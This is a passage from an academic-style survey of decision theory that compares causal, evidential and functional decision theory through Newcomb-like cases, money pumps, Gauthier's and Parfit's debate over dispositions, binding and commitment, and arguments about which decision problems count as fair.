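An evidentialist can resist that parallel. In Newcomb's problem the players' expectations differ because of the choice they are making now, whereas Eva's and Casey's differ because of a later choice that neither of them controls yet. The evidentialist can also point out that Eva never takes an option with a lower average return, given what she knows at the time, since paying the fee costs her $1,000 on average and not paying would cost her $2,000. But these replies apply only to each decision taken separately. Over the whole game, Eva still pays $2,000 to stop herself from doing something she already thinks unwise, and Casey doesn't need to.

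### A sale that followers of CDT should refuse

Followers of CDT can also get into this kind of trouble. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem still leaves with more money than she brought. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which she willingly accepts an expected loss when she could have kept her money. This is a more serious objection to a theory than that its followers earn less than a rival's. As they note, citing Skalse, any theory does worse than some other in a game that pays people for following the other one.

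In one case, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both think the seller's prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of holding $3, so on average it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 and the buyer loses 25 cents by buying it. Under EDT and theories like FDT, the buyer should keep her dollar.

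Under CDT she should buy. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be her credences, before she chooses, that the seller expected her to buy nothing, the first box or the second box. The first box is full unless the seller expected her to buy it, so her credence that it is full is *p*₀ + *p*₂. For the second box it is *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so buying it for $1 seems to bring a profit of at least 50 cents. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that the box she chose is worth only 75 cents.

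The seller can still make money if she is right only 55% of the time instead of 75%, by putting $2.10 in each box instead of $3. According to CDT, the buyer can then expect to gain at least 5 cents, but the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average.

Lewis's reply for the two-boxers has less force here, because every buyer could have kept her dollar, whatever the seller predicted. A causal theorist can still say that people who decline are wasting an opportunity. The seller usually predicts that they will decline and fills both boxes, so they pass up the chance to pay $1 for a box holding $3. But people who try to take that profit become buyers, who lose money on average.

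Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that she herself will follow CDT on Tuesday, and on Monday she evaluates that purchase as she would a stranger's, which gives it an expected loss of 25 cents. So she pays the 20 cents, although she could have kept all her money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of offers that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Like Eva, this buyer pays to avoid a choice that she knows her own theory will lead her to make.

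Some defenders of CDT will say that nobody could predict them well enough. This reply works only if they are completely unpredictable, since the seller can exploit any edge over guessing. People are somewhat predictable even when they play rock-paper-scissors, and anyone who has the source code of a deterministic computer program can predict it perfectly. Tossing a coin to choose a box might help, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin to picking a box. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin.

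Causal theorists can also change their theory. One proposal is that the buyer should follow on Tuesday whatever plan CDT would have picked on Monday. This avoids the certain loss but doesn't help when the sale is her only decision. Another proposal lets her consider several sets of credences and judge each act by the set that is worst for it. Some sets make the first box probably empty and others the second, so she declines both. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing dominates. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". The word "orthodox" matters because the case counts against choosing by the expected utility formula with a single set of credences, and a causal theorist can give that up and remain a two-boxer.

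### Wealth and wealth creation

A causal theorist might still want to explain how rational choice is connected to money. In Gallow's dialogue, the two-boxer Chloe looks for a connection. She first tries to equalise opportunities, as Wells recommends, by asking how each option would do in the long run she expects to face given her choice. Two-boxing passes this test, but the test fails in a game with two doors, where a predictor who is right 80% of the time has left $100 behind whichever door he expects her not to open. If she opens the black door, she gets $20 on average, but the white door would have given her an average of $80 in the same series of games. The reverse is true if she opens the white door, so the test makes both choices irrational.

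Choosing a door at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Chloe faces a series in which the money is behind each door half the time. Someone who opened the black door every time in that series would find the money half the time, so the predictor couldn't predict his choices with 80% reliability. Equalising the opportunities would therefore mean comparing Chloe, who is predictable, with someone who isn't.

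Chloe therefore lets each person face her own long run, and goes back to her idea of counting only the wealth that a person's choices create. In a choice between acts A and B, the amount that A adds on average is

Earned(A) = Σ P(K | A) × [U(A & K) − U(B & K)]

where each K is one of Lewis's hypotheses. Chloe's new rule is to choose the act that earns more, or loses less. The formula weights each hypothesis by its probability given the act, as EDT does, but within each hypothesis it compares the act with its alternative, as causal theorists want. In Newcomb's problem two-boxing earns $1,000 and one-boxing loses $1,000. In the door game each choice loses $60, so either is permissible. Gallow adds that choices among three or more options need a slightly different theory.

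The rule can recommend an option that leaves people poorer, as it does in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time expected the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. People who take X get $10 on average, but Y would have given them $20, so they lose $10 by Chloe's measure. People who take Y get $20, but X would have given them $90 on average, so they lose $70. Chloe has to recommend X because the loss is smaller. She accepts this because she thinks rational people can end up poor while irrational people are rewarded.

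This is harder to accept than two-boxing, since the safe $20 was there for everyone. The rule also leaves its followers open to a simple version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's sale. Subtracting $20 from every payoff doesn't change the differences that the rule compares, so its followers still take X. They then pay $20 for an envelope that will contain $10 on average, when they could have paid nothing. Chloe's measure explains why a two-boxer's being poorer need not count against her, but it doesn't prevent her from buying things at a loss.

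### A prize that changes the winner

Weatherson compares EDT with Gallow's version of CDT in a game of three steps. A fair coin lands, and only the player sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down". A demon then guesses how the coin landed. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says Down | 0 | 0 |
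| Tails, she says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says Down | 0 | 44 |

The demon wants to guess correctly. He has already predicted, almost infallibly, what she would say after heads and what she would say after tails. If he expected the same word in both cases, or if her announcement surprises him, he guesses by tossing his own coin.

After heads, every theory recommends Up. The theories divide after tails, when her expected payoffs are:

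| After tails | Demon expected Up | Demon expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| She says Up | 34 | 40 |
| She says Down | 22 | 44 |

Under EDT, she compares 34 with 44 after tails, because the demon will almost certainly have foreseen her choice, and she says Down. Her announcement therefore always reveals how the coin landed, and she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. On Gallow's theory, Up scores 34 − 22 = 12 and Down scores 44 − 40 = 4, so she says Up after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing about the coin from her announcement and has to guess, and her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

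EDT's followers end up much poorer here, and Ahmed's objection to Wells doesn't apply, because after tails all players have the same beliefs about the game. Weatherson uses the case to criticize the whole practice of arguing from wealth, not to conclude that EDT is wrong. He shows how fragile such arguments are by changing the prize of 400. If that prize is between 0 and 60, both theories give the same advice as before, but EDT's followers are richer on average. The prize is available only after heads, where the theories agree, so the part of the game in which they disagree doesn't settle which of them "wins".

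An evidentialist can correctly say in her defense that the demon never gave her a chance at the 400. He foresaw that she would say Down after tails, so when she said Up he knew that the coin had landed heads, and 40 was the most she could get. But Lewis makes the same excuse for two-boxers, and she can't use it here if she refuses to accept it from them.

She does better to insist on comparing acts among people with the same information. Among players who have seen tails, those who say Down get 44 and those who say Up average 34. The same kind of comparison favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so she is consistent, and to that extent Weatherson goes too far when he says that evidentialists can't coherently argue from wealth. But as long as credences match the actual frequencies, EDT can't lose on this comparison, because its formula calculates exactly these averages. If we instead count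 what each theory's followers take home from a whole game, EDT can lose, but so can its rivals, depending on the game.

Eva and the Monday buyer pay to avoid their own later choices. Their losses are harder to dismiss because something has gone wrong even by their own standards. Eva thinks it would be better to look at the light and then take the box free, and the buyer thinks it would be better to refuse both offers. One of them follows EDT and the other CDT, so their losses don't favour either theory over the other. Both would keep their money if they could decide in advance what to do at each stage and then stick to it.

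## Acts, policies, dispositions and algorithms as the thing judged

Eva and the Monday buyer each know of a plan that would serve them better than the choices they go on to make. Whether that counts against their theories depends on what a decision theory should assess. CDT and EDT, as philosophers usually state them, assess acts by comparing what an agent does on one occasion with the other things she could have done then. Their critics have proposed assessing policies, dispositions or algorithms instead.

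A policy, or strategy, assigns an act to each situation an agent may meet. Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* gives the example of a complete chess strategy for White, which has a move for every position. The expected utility of a policy is the average result of following it, over all the ways events might go. A disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way. Unlike a policy, which is an abstract list of answers, a disposition is a state of a person, so it can have effects before she acts on it, such as when other people notice it. An algorithm, such as the decision function in FDT, can run in more than one place.

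In Newcomb's problem, judging acts and judging dispositions give different answers, even by the same causal standard. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. The act of taking both boxes brings in an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. But if an agent is disposed to one-box before the predictor examines her, the predictor fills the box nine times out of ten, so she gets $900,000 on average. A disposition to two-box brings her $101,000 on average. EDT reaches the same figures by treating the act as evidence of the prediction, but here they measure causal effects, because the disposition helps cause the prediction. Greene accordingly traces the disagreement about Newcomb's problem to a choice between testing acts and testing decision theories.

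If the agent acquires her disposition after the prediction, or if the predictor made the forecast before she was born, the disposition does not affect what is in the box. The causal standard then favours the two-boxing disposition as well as the act of two-boxing.

### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Causal theorists can accept all of this, since they grant that someone might rationally turn herself into a one-boxer ahead of time. To conclude that one-boxing itself is rational, we need the further principle that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. The philosopher David Gauthier relied on this principle in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. According to MacIntosh's outline of the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, a disposition to behave morally towards others who share it brings a person the highest utility she can get in dealing with them. It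 is therefore rational to acquire the disposition and, by the principle, rational to act morally towards those people.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues for the step from disposition to act with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ripe next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, has no particular feeling for the neighbour, and is a poor liar. Once his own crops are in, helping would take work and gain him nothing. If he judges each act by its consequences from then on, he won't help. He knows this now, so he can't sincerely promise to help, and both men harvest alone.

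Parfit's hitchhiker is in the same position as the farmer. Gauthier proposes that a way of deliberating is rational if and only if using it does the most for the agent's aims, counting the effects of both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a promise that people believe. On his account, an act is rational if rational deliberation supports it, so the farmer should return the help. He rejects the view that returning the help is irrational but that the farmer would do well to believe it rational so that he could give his word.

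Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle tests this view in a case where keeping one's word does nobody any good. As *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers 2010) retells it, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get paid, and the money will be in your account hours before you would drink. But you can see that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and it is hard to intend something you are sure you won't do.

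Kavka thought drinking the toxin could not be rational. Gauthier thinks it is, and considers it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He imagines that you could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and the toxin on a time lock. If the billionaire would accept this as proof of your intention, a million dollars would be worth the miserable night. Making up your mind to drink would get you the same money without the night on the couch.

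The couch example gives Gauthier less support than he needs. Someone strapped to the couch has no choice left to make when the lock opens, whereas someone who has only decided to drink the toxin can still put the glass down. Kavka could agree that forming the intention was worth a great deal and still ask why she should drink now. Gauthier can answer that a person who would refuse to drink for lack of a reason could never have formed the intention. That explains why she should be glad to have the disposition to drink, but it establishes that drinking is rational only if we already accept that a rational disposition makes the acts it leads to rational.

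### Gauthier's retreat over threats

Gauthier once applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence, arguing that if it is rational to threaten retaliation, it is rational to retaliate when the threat fails. By 1994 he had changed his mind. He describes a farmer and a neighbour who share the upkeep of a lane. The neighbour plans to stop contributing because he expects the farmer to maintain the lane anyway. The farmer threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If the threat fails and the farmer carries it out, he has no usable lane, and would have been better off saying nothing and doing the work alone.

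The harvest promise is different, because a farmer who makes it and keeps it ends up better off than if he had never promised. Gauthier turned this difference into a test. An agent should stick to a commitment if she expects that to leave her better off than if she had made no commitment. Otherwise she should do whatever is now best. If someone offers $100 for an object worth that much to him, he should pay, even if he later learns that the owner would have taken $50. If someone promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he has an important interview at that time, he may break the promise. A one-boxer with a million dollars in front of her easily passes the test.

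The test also rules out some promises that would be worth making. Suppose the farmer's life will score 5 if neither man helps the other. If they help each other, luck decides whether it scores 8 (with probability 0.8) or 0. A promise that he keeps whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him. But if his luck is bad, he would have done better without the promise, and the test releases him from it. The neighbour can foresee this. A promise that the farmer keeps only if his luck is good is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, who stays at home because that gets him 9. An unconditional promise would have been worth 10 to the neighbour, but the farmer can't sincerely give one.

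Gauthier's remedy was to apply the test to a whole policy of making and keeping such promises, since the policy may benefit the agent overall even when one promise turns out badly. He applied the test to policies of making threats too, but held that no policy could justify carrying out a threat that harms the agent more than the whole policy benefits her. He conceded that no account of reasons can guarantee an agent the best prospects as judged from every point in her life.

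### Bombs and coconuts

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues that the principle fails however Gauthier words it. Parfit imagines himself on a desert island with a would-be tyrant, each able to read the other's character. The tyrant has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out his threats. Parfit's only protection is to become someone who always ignores threats, so he does, and the tyrant leaves him alone. Then, in a momentary lapse, the tyrant threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. It was rational for Parfit to acquire his disposition, so if it is also rational to act on it, he should keep the coconut and die.

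Gauthier once accepted that conclusion. He later required that the agent still have reason to think acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit answers by supposing that the disposition had already saved the agent's life once. It has then done him more good than harm, so the revised principle still makes it rational for him to die for a coconut. This is hard to defend if, as Parfit adds, rescuers have just landed on the beach and will soon free him.

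Gauthier could weaken his claim further and say it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is doing the agent good. Parfit could then rationally hand over the coconut. But this version doesn't help Gauthier defend keeping promises, because being trustworthy is useful while people are deciding whether to deal with you, but may only be a disadvantage once it is time to keep your side of the bargain and you could secretly break it. It also favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, since a disposition to one-box can do no more good once the predictor has made her prediction.

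Another of Parfit's cases comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by staying. While insane, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that this behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber that the man is mad. So Parfit adds that the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does. The beatings and the burning now achieve nothing, but they still come from a disposition it was rational to acquire.

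Someone who likes the principle could narrow it to exclude the burnt manuscripts. The robber leaves because threats are useless, and the burning is a by-product of the drug, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to one-boxing itself. The coconut is harder to exclude. The tyrant was responding to the fact that the man ignores threats, and Parfit stipulates that a disposition with an exception for disasters would not have served the man as well. If we apply the principle to promises, we have to explain why it doesn't apply to the coconut, or accept that the man should ignore the threat and die.

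Parfit also rejects Gauthier's argument that people would do better if they believed his account of rationality, because a useful belief can be false. The belief that a rational person must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie would still be false if a demon rewarded everyone who held it. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell uses Parfit's distinction to answer Yudkowsky, arguing that the two-boxer Rachel envies Irene's disposition, not her choice.

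Fisher defends judging by dispositions in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, where he repairs Gauthier's version and prefers the result to CDT. He argues that judging by dispositions better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. He doesn't think intuitions about cases give a strong reason to choose either theory.

### The excuse that she could not bind herself

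A defender of CDT or EDT can explain losses like Eva's while still judging acts. In a 2004 paper, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that rational agents who can't commit themselves in advance are exploited in some situations. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, generalizes their view into the binding principle, under which counterintuitive results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves.

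Their main example is Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which has a value of −10 for her. Suppose she treats her choice about each piece as independent of the others. Whatever she does with the other pieces, accepting one more can't change whether she accepts infinitely many, so she should accept it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she would commit to a finite number of pieces, such as the first hundred, and stay in Eden.

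The same problem arises in a finite case that Meacham describes. A man halfway between Damascus and Aleppo knows that Death is waiting in whichever city a reliable forecast named weeks ago. Whenever he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, and under CDT he should turn round. Each city is an hour away, and jackals will eat anyone still in the desert at nightfall, in five hours. So he walks back and forth for four hours, tired and thirsty, although he could have foreseen this.

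The binding principle would excuse CDT in both cases, but it helps EDT more. A follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to backing the Yankees before she heard the announcement, and to one-boxing before she saw into the transparent boxes, so her losses in those games would no longer count against EDT. A follower of CDT still ends up poor if the predictor made the prediction before she was born, because binding herself can't affect the prediction. As Meacham notes, a causal theorist who accepts the principle therefore loses some of her best replies to the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

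Meacham rejects the principle. An agent who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse a bad result in the original one. It would be unfair to blame CDT or EDT for leading to disaster without binding if every theory did, but some theories don't.

### Plans an agent made, and plans she would have made

Edward McClennen proposed one of these theories, resolute choice, in 1990. A resolute chooser resolves to follow the best plan and later does so, even if a different act would then have higher expected utility. Eva could do as well as Casey by resolving to look at the light and then take the box for free. Someone who hears about Newcomb's problem before the prediction is made could resolve to one-box and become rich.

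Under McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent should stick to a plan only if she actually resolved to follow it. Greene points out that in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns about the prediction only when she is offered the boxes. She had no earlier chance to resolve to take just one, so under resolute choice she should take both.

Meacham removes this requirement. In his theory, an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do, whether or not she ever thought about it. He called it committal decision theory in the 2009 draft and cohesive decision theory in the published paper. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, and its value is

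CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where each w is a way the world might be, iu is the agent's initial utility function, and ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows the strategy. The supposition can be causal or evidential. Her initial credences may be the first she ever had, or those she ought to have with no evidence at all. She finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that it assigns to her present situation.

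Judging strategies by an agent's initial credences may seem to require her to ignore what she has learned since. William MacAskill raised this worry with a choice of sandwiches. Someone who at first expected to prefer avocado has since tasted both fillings and prefers hummus, so surely she should have hummus. Abram Demski replied that even by her initial credences, the best strategy is to take whichever sandwich she turns out to like. Meacham makes the same point about his own theory, because a strategy assigns acts to situations, and these include the agent's current credences. His theory still has some odd results. For example, it recommends that an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar go there, even though she knows she would probably drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

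Greene tests the theory on two cases, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. He thinks the theory gives the wrong advice about smoking if the supposition in the formula is evidential. If the supposition is causal, the advice about smoking is right, but the advice about Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's initial credences about what time it is. Suppose the predictor makes her prediction at noon on July 1, 2017. Binding oneself to one-box is worth a great deal before noon and costs $1,000 afterwards, and an agent without any evidence doesn't know whether it is before or after noon.

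Let *t* be her initial credence that it is still before noon, and suppose the predictor is practically infallible. Before noon, a one-boxing strategy gets her $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. After noon it loses her $1,000. So one-boxing is the better strategy only if

*t* × 999,000 > (1 − *t*) × 1,000

which means that *t* must be greater than 0.001. Greene doubts that there is any fact about what *t* should be. Even if there is, he adds, we can push *t* below the threshold by moving the prediction closer to the earliest date on which she might be living. The theory would then recommend two-boxing, although people whose theory recommends one-boxing would still end up richer.

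### What FDT assesses

Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem, because it doesn't rely on causation and time. It only matters that the prediction depends on the agent's decision function, so the predictor could have consulted a model of her last week or before she was born. She also doesn't need to have resolved anything in advance. Greene quotes Yudkowsky and Soares, who write that followers of FDT "simply act as they would have ideally pre-committed to act".

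Gauthier had to show that a good disposition makes the acts that come from it rational. FDT does not need this principle because it treats the act as the function's output, so the best output is the rational act.

The coconut case is still a problem, though. Suppose that freedom is worth 100 to the man on the island, slavery 0 and death −1,000. The tyrant will enslave him if his function returns "give in". If it returns "ignore", the tyrant will leave him alone, except for a 1% chance of a lapse. Returning "ignore" is therefore worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, and returning "give in" is worth 0. If we treat the tyrant's reading of the man's character as a prediction of his function's output, FDT recommends that the man ignore the threat even when he knows that the lapse has happened, so Parfit's objection to the disposition becomes an objection to the output.

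### Separate verdicts

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear whether functional decision theory (FDT) is about acts, agents, characters, decision procedures or the outputs of procedures. He notes that, strictly speaking, FDT assesses the outputs of algorithms. He explains why this matters with a distinction from moral philosophy. Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they fit the best rules, so the right act may not have the best consequences. Gauthier's view does the same with dispositions instead of rules. Global utilitarianism judges everything directly by its consequences, including acts, rules and characters.

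A causal theorist can take the global approach too. She can say that before the prediction the best disposition is to one-box, and that after it the best act is to two-box. On this view, a good disposition sometimes leads to a wrong act, as on Parfit's island. Lewis took this view of nuclear deterrence, where he thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to retaliate. Gauthier objected that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replied that the policy's success requires only the intention or disposition, and that the acts that follow are "merely the unwelcome side-effects".

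The objection to giving separate verdicts on acts, policies and procedures is that they leave the agent without a single answer. With a perfect predictor, an agent told that she should be a one-boxer and should also take both boxes can't do both. Demski argues that distinguishing acts from policies and procedures only makes the case for FDT clearer. In his view, the best procedures should follow the best policies, and those policies should take the best actions. CDT and EDT fall short because in many cases each would recommend adopting a different procedure for later problems.

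The causal theorist has a reasonable answer for Newcomb's problem, because the advice about character and the advice about acts apply at different times. Last week the agent could still usefully change her character, but today she can only choose an act, so she should take both boxes. Parfit adds that, under the standard self-interest theory, people should also acquire the dispositions that will serve them best. That theory differs from Gauthier's view only in not counting every act that follows from those dispositions as rational.

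The toxin puzzle is harder to divide up in this way. The agent has to intend at midnight to drink the toxin, but she can't form that intention just by deciding to if she believes that drinking would be irrational and that she will act rationally. Parfit accepts that people may need drugs or hypnosis to acquire a disposition they think it would be irrational to act on. Gauthier considers this a defect in the theory, because it leaves a rational agent with "the task of outwitting her own rationality". A billionaire who judges intentions well would pay more of Gauthier's followers than of Parfit's, but Parfit would reply that a demon who likes pink bow ties would likewise pay more of the people who wear them.

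## Fair and unfair decision problems

A demon who can pay people for wearing pink bow ties can also pay them for following EDT, or kill anyone who follows CDT. Followers of CDT would then do very badly, but almost nobody thinks this would count against their theory. Greene compares the demon to someone who poisons every patient who receives a flu treatment and nobody else. Those patients will do worse than patients on a placebo, but we can't infer from this how well the treatment works against flu.

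For any decision theory, someone could design a problem that penalizes agents just for using it, as Yudkowsky and Soares grant for their own theory. If such problems counted, every theory would fail, and we couldn't tell which one leads to better decisions.

Anyone who judges decision theories by how rich their followers become therefore needs a reason to exclude the demon case that doesn't also exclude Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist may say that the two cases are alike, because Newcomb's predictor also rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is a good explanation only when other cases have already shown that the rewarded theory is bad. Other cases would show this about a theory that always picks the first act in alphabetical order, but whether one-boxing is irrational is still in dispute.

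### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky says payoffs in a fair problem may depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on her algorithm. For example, a problem that gives the agent $10 for choosing X is fair, but one that gives her the prize only if she chooses X for a particular reason is unfair.

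Greene calls a problem theory-extensional if its conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory, and theory-intensional if they do. He also assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited capacity to think, since mistakes and slowness would distort the comparison between theories. Similarly, nobody would fault a flu treatment for failing to cure people who only believe they have flu.

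Newcomb's problem passes all of these tests. The predictor pays the million to anyone she expects to one-box, whatever their reasons. She may base her forecast on knowing that someone follows EDT, as long as she would also pay anyone else she expected to one-box. If she withheld the million from a man just because he followed CDT, Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that she was treating him unfairly.

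*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) contains a formal definition of Newcomb-like problems that helps to make the idea precise. The agent has a policy π₀, which here is just a probability for each act. The environment may contain "dependants", such as predictors or copies of the agent, and the policy of each dependant *j* is a function of hers:

π*ⱼ* = F*ⱼ*(π₀)

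If F*ⱼ* always returns the policy it receives, the dependant is in effect a copy of the agent. To apply this to Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the probability that the agent one-boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time will expect one-boxing with probability 0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*), so the agent's average payoff is

1,000,000 × [0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)] + 1,000 × (1 − *p*) = 11,000 + 979,000*p*

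The result depends on nothing about the agent except *p*, so two people with the same *p* get the same amount on average, even if they follow different theories.

Greene adds a restriction that would exclude some versions of the case. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the agent's decision theory had no causal influence on it. Greene thinks comparing payoffs would then test whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares do not impose this restriction.

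### Payments for what an agent would have done

The transparent-box version is harder to classify as fair or unfair. Someone who would take both boxes if she saw that they were full will usually find the big one empty. When that happens, she loses a million dollars because of what she would have done in a situation she never faced.

This problem is fair by Greene's condition, since the predictor's rule refers to an expected act and not to any theory. It is also fair by Yudkowsky's definition, which lets payoffs depend on an agent's policy, including what the policy prescribes in situations that don't arise. For Yudkowsky and Soares, whether it is fair depends on what counts as part of the dilemma. They regard it as unfair to punish an agent in one problem for behaving rationally in another, and their example is a mind reader who gives a million dollars to people who would two-box in Newcomb's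 problem. A causal theorist looking at an empty box could make the same complaint. She might say that choosing in front of an empty box and choosing in front of a full one are separate problems, and that she is being punished in the first for how she would behave in the second.

They can reply that both situations belong to a single game, which begins with the prediction. But someone could also describe the mind reader's gift and a later Newcomb problem as a single game. To tell the cases apart, we need a rule for where one problem ends and the next begins, and their informal definition doesn't supply one.

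Greene's condition needs no such rule, but the mind reader meets it, because he too responds to an expected act. No theory can do best in every problem that meets the condition. If one mind reader pays people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem and another pays people who would two-box, a theory's followers will miss one of the payments whichever act it recommends there. Greene suspects this himself and doesn't find it troubling, because no act is the most effective in all circumstances either.

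In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) give a general argument for letting payoffs depend on policies. They look for a procedure that would identify the best action available to any agent in any environment, and argue that it should first choose a policy and then apply it to what the agent observes. An agent who chooses this way can always adopt the policy of reacting to each observation as it comes, but one who only reacts to observations can't always imitate the best policy.

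In one of their cases, a stock-trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and perfectly predicts how the program would respond to a message requesting $100 million. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The researcher explains all this in the message.

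If the program follows EDT, it pays. Given that it has received the message, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so paying seems to cost $100 million and refusing $150 million. But paying can't prevent a scandal. The average losses of the two policies are:

- paying: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- refusing: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

The researcher responds only to the facts about the scandal and to what the program would do, so the case is fair if outcomes in a fair problem may depend on an agent's policy. Followers of CDT and FDT would refuse to pay. A definition of fairness that favours one-boxers in Newcomb's problem therefore doesn't favour EDT in every problem.

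The argument for choosing policies also depends on which problems count as fair. If a demon fined everyone who chose by policy, agents who reacted to their observations would do better, even if both groups would perform the same acts. Soares and Fallenstein can ignore the demon only if they have a reason to exclude problems in which the method of choosing affects the outcome independently of the acts chosen.

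### Acting differently from Fiona

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition faces a technical obstacle. Suppose Fiona follows FDT, and someone who has a copy of her punishes anyone who chooses the same act as the copy. Fiona always loses, because she and the copy choose alike. Carl, who follows CDT, may win. The rule depends only on acts and is the same for both players, but the game still seems unfair to Fiona.

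They suggest comparing Fiona's result in this game with Carl's result in a game called "act differently from Carl", which he always loses, so neither theory does better. They concede that they don't know how to make such substitutions in a principled, general way, or whether a matching problem always exists.

The formal definition with dependants helps explain what has gone wrong. Something counts as a dependant only if it depends on the agent's policy from her point of view, so the definition is partly subjective. Fiona sees the copy as a dependant whose policy always matches hers, while Carl sees it as a fixed part of the environment. On this definition they face different problems, although they play by the same rules.

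### A losing problem for every theory

In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) shows how to construct a problem of this kind for any decision theory X, without copying any agent. An agent may take only one of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if X permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. The agent knows this rule.

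Now let Y be a rival theory designed to do well here. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one act, so there are three possibilities:

| What X permits | Opaque box | Follower of X gets | What Y recommends | Follower of Y gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | Transparent box | $1,000 |
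| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | Transparent box | $1,000 |

In the last row, X may let its followers choose at random. Someone who takes the opaque box with probability *p* then gets $1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average. A follower of X who always takes the transparent box does as well as anyone, but following X doesn't guarantee that choice. We could amend X to require the transparent box in this problem, but then Skalse can apply his recipe to the amended theory. If a theory's advice varies with an agent's initial credences, the rule for filling the box can depend on those too.

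Suppose X is FDT. If Fiona's decision function returns "opaque", then FDT permits taking the opaque box, so that box is empty and she gets nothing. If the function returns "transparent", she gets $1,000. Under FDT, she should therefore take the transparent box, even though she can work out that the opaque box holds $2,000. Carl, who can also work this out, takes the opaque box and gets $2,000, twice as much as Fiona.

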